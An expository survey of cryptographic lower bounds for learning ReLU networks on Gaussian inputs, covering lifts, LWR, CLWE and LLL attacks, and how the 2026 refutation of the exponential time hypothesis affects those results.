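Cryptographic problems usually have inputs made of bits or whole numbers. In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi showed how to convert such a problem into one with Gaussian inputs and exact labels. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) call this method a lift in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*.

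Suppose $f$ is a network with outputs between 0 and 1 that is hard to learn on uniformly random bits, and we have an example $(b,f(b))$. For each bit, we draw an independent standard Gaussian variable and make it positive if the bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. The resulting vector $z$ is exactly standard Gaussian, and its signs determine $b$. So $(z,f(b))$ is a correct example of the function that recovers $b$ from the signs of $z$ and then applies $f$.

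Unfortunately, the sign function jumps at zero, and a ReLU network with weights of polynomial size can only climb from 0 to 1 along a ramp. Let $N_1(t)$ be 0 below $-\delta$, 1 above $\delta$ and linear in between. If some coordinate of $z$ lies within $\delta$ of zero, $f(N_1(z))$ may differ from $f(b)$, and we cannot work it out from the example. Daniely and Vardi mask these inputs. They use a second function $N_2(t)$ with the shape of a trapezoid, which equals 1 for $|t|\le\delta$ and 0 for $|t|\ge2\delta$, and define the lifted network

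$$F(z)=\max\Big(f(N_1(z))-\sum_jN_2(z_j),\,0\Big).$$

If a coordinate lies within $\delta$ of zero, the sum is at least 1, so $F(z)=0$ whatever $f$ does there. If no coordinate does, $N_1$ gives the exact signs. In both cases

$$F(z)=\max\Big(f(b)-\sum_jN_2(z_j),\,0\Big),$$

which we can compute from $f(b)$ and $z$. Each example on bits therefore becomes a Gaussian example with an exactly correct label. When every coordinate is at least $2\delta$ from zero, $F(z)$ equals $f(b)$. With $d=1000$ and $\delta=0.0001$, this happens for about 85% of inputs, so a learner that predicts $F$ accurately also predicts $f$.

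The ramp and the outer maximum add two hidden layers. Daniely and Vardi start from two-layer networks on bits, so their hard networks on Gaussian inputs have four layers. They call these networks "depth-3" because they do not count the ReLU on the output as a layer. The networks need only $d^\varepsilon$ hidden neurons for any constant $\varepsilon>0$, and the hardness result also applies to improper learners.

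The hard functions on bits come from the *local pseudorandom generators* behind Daniely and Vardi's result for arbitrary inputs. Each example lists $k$ random positions in a secret string of $n$ bits, and a fixed rule computes its label from the bits at those positions. For every power $c$, some constant $k$ and some rule are conjectured to give $n^c$ labels that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell from coin flips. One candidate rule XORs a few bits with the majority vote of some others. Its proposers conjecture that 10 bits in the XOR and 73 in the vote are enough for $n^2$ labels.

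Lists of positions are not independent random bits, so the proof must embed them in a simple distribution. It writes each position as a block of $n$ bits with a single 0 marking the position. If every bit is independently 0 with probability $1/n$, a block contains exactly one 0 about 37% of the time. All $k$ blocks do so with probability about $e^{-k}$, which does not shrink as $n$ grows. The proof draws random strings from this distribution and replaces each one that encodes a list of positions with the next real example, which leaves the distribution unchanged. Every other string gets the label 1. A learner with a small enough error must then predict the real labels, which it cannot do if they are pseudorandom. For Gaussian inputs, the proof converts each coordinate to a bit by cutting at the value that a standard Gaussian falls below with probability $1/n$, instead of at zero.

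Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, tested whether these networks are hard only because their weights are finely tuned. They let an adversary choose the weights and then added a little random noise to each. Under the same assumption, ReLU networks of depth three by their count remain hard to learn on Gaussian inputs. For two layers, they proved hardness only when the adversary also chooses the input distribution, to which they add noise as well. On Gaussian inputs, noise on the weights makes two-layer networks easier to learn if they have at most $d$ hidden weight vectors. The noise typically makes those vectors linearly independent, and efficient algorithms exist for that case.

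### Three layers and exact labels

Chen and colleagues removed one layer from the lift. Their version works for functions of the form $f(x)=\sigma(h(x))$, where $h$ has one hidden layer fewer than $f$ and takes only polynomially many whole-number values. Parity has this form, since $h$ can count the ones inside the secret subset and $\sigma$ can check whether the count is odd. Such a function is a sum over the possible values of $h$:

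$$f(x)=\sum_t\sigma(t)\,\mathbf 1[h(x)=t].$$

The outer maximum becomes unnecessary if each term can vanish by itself when a coordinate is near zero. For this, Chen and colleagues need a two-layer network that takes the mask values $s_j=N_2(z_j)$ as inputs and outputs 0 whenever one of them equals 1. With two coordinates, any function $\psi$ gives a combination with this property:

$$\psi(s_1,s_2)-\psi(1,s_2)-\psi(s_1,1)+\psi(1,1).$$

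At $s_1=1$ the first two terms cancel, and so do the last two. With $d$ coordinates the same pattern has $2^d$ terms. Chen and colleagues shorten it to size $d^{\Theta(m)}$, where $m$ grows very slowly with $d$. The shortened formula fails only when more than $m$ coordinates are near zero, which is rare. They then add unused coordinates to raise the dimension until the network's size is polynomial in it. Because of this padding, the hardness assumption must hold against algorithms that take slightly more than polynomial time.

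Applying the lift to parity shows unconditionally that every SQ learner for noiseless three-layer ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs needs more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial. Researchers had doubted that such a bound was possible for real-valued labels. Vempala and Wilmes had shown that a few statistical queries are enough for any class in which two different functions almost never give the same output. This argument does not apply to lifted parities, because two of them give the same output wherever the underlying parities agree, which is on half of the inputs.

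However, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the parity bound is poor evidence that the problem is hard for every algorithm. A learner can discard every input with a coordinate near zero, read off the signs of the remaining inputs' coordinates, and find the subset by Gaussian elimination.

The hardness proof for all algorithms uses *learning with rounding* (LWR). The secret $w$ and the input $x$ are vectors of whole numbers modulo $q$. The label is the remainder of $w\cdot x$ modulo $q$, rounded to one of $p$ levels. With $q=100$ and $p=10$, for example, a remainder of 37 gives the label 0.4. LWR hides the secret by rounding instead of adding random error as LWE does, so its labels are a fixed function of the input and a network can compute them without noise. Since $w\cdot x$ is a whole number of polynomial size and $\sigma$ computes the label from it, the shorter lift applies. If LWR with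 polynomial $q$ is hard for algorithms that run in slightly more than polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm learns noiseless three-layer ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs to every inverse-polynomial loss.

Without the lift, the LWR function is already a two-layer network on uniformly random bits, so noiseless two-layer networks are hard to learn on that distribution under a similar assumption.

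Lifting also works for learners that can query the label of any input. To answer a query at $z$, one looks up $f$ at the signs of $z$ and subtracts the mask. Chen and colleagues use this to show that, if LWE is hard, networks with some constant number of layers are hard to learn on Gaussian inputs even with queries. By contrast, *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* cites an algorithm that uses queries to learn two-layer networks in polynomial time, with offsets and output weights of either sign, as long as the weights are polynomially bounded. Any hardness of learning these networks on Gaussian inputs must therefore come from being limited to random examples.

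### Exact labels from worst-case lattice problems

The evidence that LWR is hard is weaker than the evidence for LWE. Known reductions from LWE to LWR with a polynomial modulus $q$ require $q$ to exceed the number of examples by a sufficient factor. A polynomial-time learner may use any polynomial number of examples, so these reductions don't prove hardness against all such learners for any fixed polynomial $q$.

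*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, November 2026) removes this restriction with a different rounding rule. The input is a random $d \times N$ matrix $M$ with entries modulo a prime $q$, and the secret is a vector $s$ of length $N$. Their product $u=Ms$ modulo $q$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Apart from corrections near the two ends of the list, the label depends only on the number, modulo $q$, of entries that are smaller than the one before. One choice of $q$, $d$ and $N$ now works for every polynomial number of examples. Any efficient algorithm, classical or quantum, that distinguishes the labels from random ones would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the hardest instances of standard lattice problems. The proof checker Lean has verified this reduction.

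A three-layer ReLU network of polynomial size can compute the label, divided by $q$, on inputs from the grid $\{0,\dots,q-1\}^{dN}$. Its first hidden layer does the rounding and its second takes the remainder. If the lattice problems are hard, no polynomial-time learner reaches a squared loss of $1/100$ with probability $2/3$ for every such network, while the trivial predictor has a loss of about $1/12$. The result covers quantum learners that receive ordinary examples and output a classical description of any efficiently computable function, but not learners that receive examples in quantum superposition.

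Qian's parameters are polynomial but very large, with $q$ growing like $N^{64}$ and $d$ like $N^{160}$. The inputs are also uniform on a grid rather than Gaussian. The original lift, which adds two hidden layers, should extend the family to Gaussian inputs and give five-layer networks that are hard to learn with exact labels under a worst-case lattice assumption.

### A problem whose inputs are already Gaussian

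Lifting costs at least one layer, so it does not reach two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs. The route to those starts from *continuous learning with errors* (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev and colleagues introduced in 2021. The secret is a random unit vector $w$ in $d$ dimensions. Each example consists of a standard Gaussian vector $x$ and the number

$$z=\gamma\,w\cdot x+\xi \pmod 1,$$

where $\xi$ is a small Gaussian error. The task is to tell such pairs from pairs in which $z$ is uniformly random and independent of $x$. Geometrically, the examples with $z$ close to 0 lie near a stack of parallel sheets, perpendicular to $w$ and $1/\gamma$ apart. For $d=1000$ and $\gamma=2\sqrt d\approx63$, the spacing is 0.016, while the cloud of points has standard deviation 1 in every direction.

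Bruna and colleagues tied this task to GapSVP, the problem of deciding whether a lattice's shortest nonzero vector is shorter than a given length $t$ or at least $\alpha t$ long, where $\alpha$ is a polynomial in the dimension. They proved that if $\gamma\ge2\sqrt d$ and the error $\xi$ has any inverse-polynomial size, an efficient algorithm that does noticeably better than guessing on CLWE gives an efficient quantum algorithm for every instance of GapSVP. Cryptographers widely believe that no such quantum algorithm exists.

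Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, turned CLWE into a learning problem by applying a cosine to $z$. Because $\cos(2\pi t)$ has period 1, taking the remainder modulo 1 makes no difference, and

$$\cos(2\pi z)=\cos(2\pi(\gamma\,w\cdot x+\xi)).$$

This differs from $\cos(2\pi\gamma\,w\cdot x)$ by at most $2\pi|\xi|$, so a CLWE example becomes a slightly noisy example of the cosine target on which Shamir showed that gradient descent stalls. Weak learning is hard for every polynomial-time algorithm at every inverse-polynomial noise level, and the same holds for any periodic function that does not change too sharply. The obstacle is computational, because when the noise is below a small constant, an exponential-time search learns the target from roughly $d\log\gamma$ examples, up to a term that depends on the noise.

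The proof bounds the size of the noise but not its form, so it rules out only learners that tolerate arbitrary, adversarial errors of that size. Large enough adversarial errors can make much simpler targets hard to learn. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) shows that, if CLWE is hard, it can be infeasible to detect whether $\pm1$ labels are slightly more often $+1$ than $-1$ on one side of an unknown plane through the origin. In that setting, even a single threshold neuron is hard to learn.

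### From lattices to a two-layer network

Li and colleagues replaced the adversarial noise with ordinary Gaussian noise and the cosine with an actual two-layer ReLU network. Their first step is to add fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the label $\phi(z)$, where $\phi$ is a function with period 1 and slopes between $-1$ and 1. If $\xi$ has standard deviation $s$, a converted example is nearly indistinguishable from $\phi(\gamma\,w\cdot x)$ plus pure Gaussian noise. The total variation distance between the two, which bounds the advantage of any test, is at most

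$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}.$$

Over $m$ examples the distance is at most $m$ times as large. For a learner that uses a million examples with label noise $\sigma=0.01$, starting from CLWE with $s=10^{-10}$ keeps the total distance below 0.005. Since CLWE is hard for every inverse-polynomial $s$, we can choose $s$ based on how many examples the learner needs.

The second step uses a weak learner to solve CLWE, with the same kind of test as in the proofs from random formulas. The reduction converts pairs $(x,z)$ of unknown origin into labelled examples and trains the learner on some of them. It then compares the loss of the learner's hypothesis on the rest with its loss on artificial examples with random labels. If the pairs came from CLWE, the first loss is lower by some inverse polynomial $\varepsilon$, and somewhat more than $1/\varepsilon^2$ test examples are enough to detect the difference.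 The test again works for improper learners, and here weak learning is enough.

For the third step, Li and colleagues choose a periodic function that a ReLU network can reproduce exactly. An approximation to the cosine would add an error of its own, which the Gaussian noise might not hide. Their $\phi$ is a triangle wave that goes up and down between $-\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$ with slope $1$ or $-1$. For a whole number $R$, the network

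$$(t+R)_+-(t-R)_++2\sum_{k=1}^{2R}\Big[\big(t+R+\tfrac14-k\big)_+-\big(t+R+\tfrac34-k\big)_+\Big],$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ is the ReLU, equals $\phi(t)$ for every $t$ between $-R$ and $R$ and is 0 outside. The first neuron starts the wave at $-R$ with slope 1. Each neuron in the sum then bends it by 2, alternately down and up, and the second neuron in the formula switches it off at $R$. This takes $4R+2$ neurons. Setting $t=\gamma\,w\cdot x$ gives a two-layer network on $d$-dimensional inputs, in which all the hidden neurons share the single direction $w$.

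The number $\gamma\,w\cdot x$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\gamma=2\sqrt d$, so the network differs from the periodic function only on inputs more than $R/\gamma$ standard deviations from the centre. To make such inputs negligibly rare, $R$, and therefore the width, must grow faster than $\sqrt{d\log d}$. At $d=1000$, a network that covers six standard deviations has $R=380$ and 1,522 neurons, and about one input in 500 million falls outside its range.

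The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width that grows faster than $\sqrt{d\log d}$, with offsets and output weights of both signs, on standard Gaussian inputs. The labels have independent Gaussian noise, whose variance can be any inverse polynomial. If a polynomial-time algorithm weakly learns this class, then a polynomial-time quantum algorithm approximates GapSVP within a polynomial factor. For the triangle wave, the trivial predictor has a loss of about $1/48\approx0.021$. Under the lattice assumption, every efficient learner fails to beat that loss by even $1/d^{10}$ on at least one such network.

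Padding the input with irrelevant coordinates, as in Klivans and Sherstov's proof, reduces the width further relative to the input dimension $d$, so networks with only $d^\varepsilon$ neurons are also hard to learn, for any constant $\varepsilon>0$. But polynomial-time algorithms exist for networks with a constant number of neurons.

*Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for two-layer networks without offsets whose output weights are all positive. The algorithm tolerates label noise of any finite variance, so noise alone does not make shallow networks hard to learn. The hard networks have offsets, and their output weights cancel one another. Their hidden weight vectors are also all parallel, an arrangement that a small random change to the weights would destroy.

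Trained networks have had some success on related data. *TAPAS* (2025) provides LWE datasets for training AI models and baseline results for attacks by such models. The attacks train transformers on samples simplified by lattice reduction, and they recover secrets in which most entries are zero and the rest are small. The hardness results concern secrets without this structure, so the attacks do not contradict them.

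The table lists the lower bounds for Gaussian and uniform inputs. All of them allow the learner to output any efficiently computable function.

| Proof | Layers | Inputs | Label noise | Assumption | What is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Vardi | 4 | Gaussian | none | local pseudorandom generators | small error |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 | Gaussian | none | LWR, slightly beyond polynomial time | inverse-polynomial loss |
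| Chen and colleagues | 3 | Gaussian | none | none, but SQ learners only | inverse-polynomial loss |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | uniform bits | none | LWR | small error |
| Qian | 3 | uniform on a grid | none | worst-case lattice problems, quantum | loss of 1/100 |
| Song, Zadik and Bruna | one periodic neuron | Gaussian | adversarial, inverse-polynomial | worst-case lattice problems, quantum | weak learning |
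| Li and colleagues | 2 | Gaussian | Gaussian, inverse-polynomial | worst-case lattice problems, quantum | weak learning |

### What changes when the labels are exact

The argument of Li and colleagues still works when the noise is well below any inverse polynomial. A learner that succeeds with $\sigma=2^{-d^{\eta}}$, for a constant $\eta<\tfrac12$, would approximate GapSVP in $n$ dimensions within a factor of $2^{O(n^{\eta/(1-\eta)})}$. For $\eta=\tfrac13$ the factor is $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$. The standard polynomial-time method, the LLL algorithm of Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász from 1982, only guarantees a factor of $2^{O(n)}$. The argument fails once the noise is exponentially small in $d$, and learning periodic neurons becomes easy when the noise is small enough.

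Song, Zadik and Bruna showed this for the cosine neuron. With an exact label $y_i=\cos(2\pi\gamma\,w\cdot x_i)$, the learner can invert the cosine. The result $r_i=\arccos(y_i)/2\pi$ determines the hidden product up to a sign and a whole number:

$$\gamma\,w\cdot x_i=\epsilon_ir_i+K_i,\qquad \epsilon_i=\pm1,\quad K_i\text{ a whole number}.$$

If the learner knew every $\epsilon_i$ and $K_i$, it could find $\gamma w$ by solving linear equations. To find them, it takes $d+1$ examples. These are $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions, so some combination $\sum_i\lambda_ix_i$ is zero, and the learner can compute the $\lambda_i$ from the inputs. Taking the product with $\gamma w$ gives

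$$\sum_i\epsilon_i\,(\lambda_ir_i)+\sum_iK_i\,\lambda_i=0.$$

The numbers $\lambda_ir_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are known, and the unknowns are small whole numbers.

A one-dimensional example shows how this determines the answer. Suppose the hidden multiplier $\gamma w$ is 5.3 and the inputs are 1 and 0.73. The hidden products are 5.3 and 3.869, but the learner sees only their distances to the nearest whole number, 0.3 and 0.131. The second product must be 0.73 times the first, so the learner can try 0.3, 1.3, 2.3 and so on for the first. When it tries 5.3, the second product is 3.869, which matches the observed distance of 0.131. The candidate 4.3 nearly matches too, since it gives 3.139, which is 0.139 from a whole number. A label error that shifted these distances by 0.01 could make 4.3 fit as well as 5.3.

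In high dimensions there are exponentially many combinations of whole numbers to try, so the learner instead translates the equation into a search for a short vector in a lattice and runs LLL. LLL may return a vector exponentially longer than the shortest, and such a vector does not help solve CLWE with ordinary noise. With enough correct digits, every false solution needs whole numbers so large that its vector is longer than any LLL could return, so LLL has to return the true solution. The method takes polynomial time and only $d+1$ examples, but the noise must be at most about $e^{-d^3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For $d=30$, that is about $10^{-11{,}700}$. SQ learners cannot use this method, because averages with a realistic error do not preserve the digits.

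The same approach should work on exact labels from the triangle-wave networks of Li and colleagues, because the label gives the hidden product up to a sign and a multiple of one half, and the product has the same linear structure. Those networks are therefore poor candidates for proving that two-layer networks are hard to learn without noise. Rounding functions such as LWR are better candidates, since LLL is not known to break them and they already give hardness for two-layer networks on random bits. On Gaussian inputs, though, a network must turn the coordinates into bits before it can apply the rounding function, and all known lifts add at least one hidden layer to do this.

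The question was still open in October 2026, when *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* listed the known lower bounds for two-layer ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs. The only bounds it listed for exact labels apply to correlational-query algorithms. The only one it listed for all algorithms, a theorem of Li and colleagues, assumes label noise. The paper also described it as an open question whether a fully polynomial-time algorithm can learn networks without offsets whose output weights can be positive or negative.

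## How secure are the assumptions behind the hardness results?

Every lower bound that covers all polynomial-time algorithms assumes that some other problem has no fast algorithm. If someone finds one, the proof remains correct but no longer shows that learning is hard. This happened in 2015 to a family of results within learning theory, and in October 2026 to results that used the exponential time hypothesis. Researchers also attacked lattice problems in 2026. Most of the theorems about Gaussian inputs rely on these problems, but the successful attacks concern a special type of lattice that those theorems do not use.

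Lower bounds for statistical and correlational queries are unconditional, meaning they use no unproven assumption. No new algorithm can refute them, but they don't rule out methods outside those query models, such as Gaussian elimination. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) cites the October refutations as a reason to prove more unconditional bounds in complexity theory. Results that month refuted both the exponential time hypothesis and the belief that finding three numbers that sum to zero in a list of $n$ numbers takes about $n^2$ steps.

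### The exponential time hypothesis is false

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of $n$ variables, with three to each clause, can be made true. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant $c>0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least $2^{cn}$. The assumption $\mathrm{P}\neq\mathrm{NP}$ rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, but by assuming ETH, researchers have proved that specific exponential or brute-force methods are close to optimal.

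OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published its own, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found ten days earlier with no human input. The proof checker Lean has verified both. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm handles clauses of any fixed length, and even counts the satisfying assignments, in time

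$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

times a polynomial. A stronger version of the hypothesis, SETH, implies ETH and so falls with it. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported an 18-page self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

The saving grows very slowly. If we ignore the constant and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent is $0.97n$ for a million variables and still $0.32n$ for $2^{1000}$ variables. But the exponent of this single algorithm eventually drops below $cn$ for every $c > 0$. The algorithm therefore also refutes the weaker "uniform" form of ETH, which, according to *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026), is only the claim that no single algorithm can do this.

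The new running time still exceeds every polynomial, so the refutation does not bear on $\mathrm{P}\neq\mathrm{NP}$. The new algorithm also does not speed up NP-complete problems in general. For example, translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm is slower than existing methods. Fortnow notes that giving every problem in NP a subexponential algorithm would require a 3-SAT algorithm that runs in time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, which is far faster than the new one.

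*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the theory built on ETH a weaker assumption can recover. That assumption is the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), proposed by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt in 1990, which says that no algorithm solves formulas of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any constant $\varepsilon>0$. The new algorithm is consistent with SH because its exponent is $n^{1-o(1)}$. Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on $n$ variables in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any constant $\varepsilon>0$. The proof has to handle formulas much longer than $n$, because $n$ variables allow about $n^3$ clauses. It splits each formula into $2^{O(n^{1-\delta})}$ formulas, each with only $O(n^{1+C\delta})$ clauses for some constant $C$. For small $\delta$, a fast algorithm for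 short formulas then gives a fast algorithm for all 3-SAT formulas.

Most lower bounds are now only slightly weaker. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into a problem of size $N=(n+m)^2$. ETH ruled out algorithms that run in time $2^{o(\sqrt N)}$, and SH still rules out algorithms that run in time $2^{N^{0.49}}$.

### What happens to the results on training small networks

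Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier (2022), in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality*, studied how the time needed to fit a two-layer ReLU network to $n$ data points depends on the dimension $d$ of the data. A single neuron can be fitted by trying every way a hyperplane can separate the points where the neuron is active from the rest. There are about $n^d$ such splits, and if the loss is convex, fitting the weights for each split is a convex problem. They proved that this brute-force method is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds.

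That conclusion is no longer supported, but they also proved that the problem is W[1]-hard in $d$. If $\mathrm{FPT}\neq\mathrm{W[1]}$, no algorithm can find $k$ mutually connected vertices (a *clique*) in a graph with $N$ vertices in time $f(k)\,N^c$, where the power $c$ does not depend on $k$. For training, the same assumption implies that the power of $n$ must grow with $d$. ETH implies $\mathrm{FPT}\neq\mathrm{W[1]}$, but the reverse implication is not known, so this part of the result still stands.

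SH is enough to recover most of the remaining ETH bound. Suppose we divide the clauses of a formula of size $s$ into $k$ groups, create one vertex for each way of satisfying a group, and connect two vertices in different groups if their assignments agree. A clique with one vertex from each group then gives a satisfying assignment. If $k=s^\delta$, the graph has $2^{O(s^{1-\delta})}$ vertices, and an algorithm that finds $k$-cliques in time $2^{\mathrm{poly}(k)}N^{k^{1-\varepsilon}}$ would solve the formula in time $2^{O(s^{1-\delta\varepsilon})}$, provided $\delta$ is small enough, which contradicts SH. The reduction behind the ETH bound makes $d$ proportional to $k$, so SH also rules out fitting a single ReLU neuron in time $2^{\mathrm{poly}(d)}\,n^{d^{1-\varepsilon}}$.

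Goel, Klivans and colleagues proved in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2021) that finding the single ReLU neuron with the smallest squared loss on a training set is NP-hard. For two or more neurons, the problem is NP-hard even when some network of the prescribed size fits every label exactly. These two theorems assume only $\mathrm{P}\neq\mathrm{NP}$, so they still hold. The paper also gives lower bounds on how the running time grows as the tolerated error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Under one of these bounds, any proper learner for a single ReLU neuron takes time exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$. An improper learner takes less time, so this bound gave the first proof that proper learning of a ReLU neuron is harder than improper learning.

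Those bounds in $\varepsilon$ use two further hypotheses, each for different theorems. The first, Gap-ETH, is the hypothesis that it takes exponential time even to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the clauses. An algorithm that decides satisfiability also makes this distinction, so Gap-ETH is false. Brunner and colleagues show that SH implies a slightly weaker gap version, in which $2^{m^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps are not enough for formulas with $m$ clauses. Polynomial-time reductions from the gap problem therefore still give lower bounds, with slightly smaller exponents.

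The second hypothesis is that approximating the densest subgraph with a given number of vertices takes exponential time. On graphs with $N$ vertices and $O(N)$ edges, this problem can be written as 3-SAT with $O(N)$ variables, one for each vertex, one for each edge and $O(N)$ more for counting. The new algorithm therefore solves it in time $2^{o(N)}$, so any hypothesis that it takes exponential time on such sparse graphs is false. SH is known to rule out only polynomial-time algorithms for approximating densest subgraphs, so the bounds that used the second hypothesis need a new version of it.

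Lower bounds only slightly above polynomial are the hardest to recover. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023) cites a theorem by Koch, Strassle and Tan that, under a randomised version of ETH, no learner that returns a DNF formula (an OR of ANDs) can learn DNF formulas of size $s$ under arbitrary input distributions in time $n^{\tilde O(\log\log s)}$. The new algorithm refutes this version of ETH too. Bounds this close to polynomial typically come from reductions of nearly exponential size. For example, if a reduction turns 3-SAT on $n$ variables into a problem of size $N=2^{n/\log n}$, ETH excluded time $N^{c\log n}$ for that problem. SH gives no lower bound here, because it allows a 3-SAT algorithm that takes time $2^{n/(\log n)^2}$, which is less than $N$.

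According to Brunner and colleagues, Xiaoyu Li's *What does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis mean for learning theory?* (2026) considers a family of hypotheses, one for each constant $c$, that no randomised algorithm solves formulas of length $L$ in time $2^{L/(\log L)^c}$. The October algorithms refute these hypotheses for $c<\tfrac12$ and leave them open for larger $c$. If the hypothesis holds for $c=0.6$, a reduction that turns formulas of length proportional to $n$ into instances of size $N=2^{n/\log n}$ still rules out algorithms that run in time $N^{(\log n)^{0.4}}$, up to a constant in the exponent, which is more than polynomial in $N$.

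### An earlier refutation, and the theorems that outlived it

In 2013, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz assumed that random constraint problems are hard to refute for a broad family of constraint types. From this they derived their result on intersections of halfspaces. They also concluded that no efficient improper learner can learn DNF formulas, or come within a constant factor of the error of the best halfspace when no halfspace fits the labels perfectly.

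*How to Refute a Random CSP* (Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer, 2015) gives an algorithm that refutes the assumption. In the simplest case of the idea, each constraint requires a majority of three literals (variables or their negations) to be true. Write true as $+1$ and false as $-1$. Each satisfied constraint contributes at least 1 to the sum of all literals, so an assignment that satisfies $m$ constraints gives a total of at least $m$. But the total cannot exceed the sum, over all variables, of the absolute difference between the number of positive and negated occurrences. For 1,000 variables and 10,000 random constraints, this upper limit is about 4,400, which is less than 10,000, so no assignment satisfies the formula.

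The general algorithm applies the same test to products of up to $t$ literals. It works with about $n^{t/2}$ constraints whenever no distribution over the satisfying assignments of a single constraint makes every group of $t$ literals look uniformly random. The 2013 assumption included constraint types whose $t$ is too small for it to hold. For an OR of $K$ literals, the test fails when $t<K$, because a uniformly random assignment with an odd number of true literals always satisfies the OR, yet any $K-1$ of its literals look uniformly random. The algorithm then needs about $n^{K/2}$ clauses, which is why Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz could rebuild their theorem about DNF formulas on random $K$-SAT.

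Researchers have since proved the other two conclusions from different assumptions. Daniely and Vardi proved the result on intersections of halfspaces from an assumption about local pseudorandom generators, and Tiegel proved a slightly weaker version from the assumed hardness of lattice problems. In *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2016), Daniely showed that predicting nearly as well as the best halfspace is hard if random XOR formulas are hard to refute.

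The case of DNF formulas now also rests on lattices. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, studies *juntas*, functions of $N$ bits that depend on at most $\kappa$ of them. Exhaustive search learns them in time $N^{O(\kappa)}$. Suppose that no algorithm solves LWE in dimension $n$ in time $2^{O(n^\beta)}$, for one fixed $\beta$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1. Then no polynomial-time learner, proper or improper, succeeds on arbitrary inputs once $\kappa$ reaches about

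$$(\log N)^{1/\beta-1}(\log\log N)^2.$$

Every such function is an OR of at most $2^\kappa$ ANDs, so this is also the first proof based on LWE that DNF formulas of polynomial size are hard to learn. Vardi lists another proof, by Applebaum, Bui and colleagues (2025), which assumes that a noisy parity problem with sparse equations is hard.

The refutation of ETH does not undermine the assumptions about random $K$-SAT and local generators used in these proofs. In a local generator with an $n$-bit seed, each output bit is a constraint on a few seed bits, so the October algorithm can find the seed in time $2^{o(n)}$. The learning theorems assume only that finding it takes more than polynomial time. This weak assumption limits what the theorems can show. *On Learning vs. Refutation* points out that even the strongest plausible conjecture about random $K$-SAT gives only a quasipolynomial lower bound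 for learning DNF formulas, while the best known algorithm takes time exponential in about $n^{1/3}$.

### Structured and unstructured lattices

The lattice theorems for neural networks ultimately use problems on general lattices, in which the basis vectors can be anything. Practical cryptography mostly uses *structured* lattices, which come from multiplication in a ring of polynomials. In the ring of degree 4 where $X^4=-1$, multiplying by a fixed polynomial with coefficients $a_0,\dots,a_3$ corresponds to the matrix

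$$\begin{pmatrix}a_0&-a_3&-a_2&-a_1\\a_1&a_0&-a_3&-a_2\\a_2&a_1&a_0&-a_3\\a_3&a_2&a_1&a_0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Four numbers determine all 16 entries of a 4 × 4 block. At degree 1,024, a key needs about a thousand numbers instead of a million. A module lattice of rank $k$ is built from a small grid of such blocks.

In late November 2026, Anthropic released papers on both kinds of lattice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, describes the main result, a quantum algorithm for certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of ring-LWE. For rings of degree $n$, where $n$ is a power of two, and modules of fixed rank, the algorithm runs in time $n^{O(\log n)}$. If we ignore constants, this is about $2^{400}$ at a degree of one million, whereas the exponent for earlier attacks is proportional to one million.

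The algorithm does not threaten encryption in use. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the speedup appears only at extremely large degrees, while standardised schemes use fixed degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. According to CIRG, even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard parameters this way.

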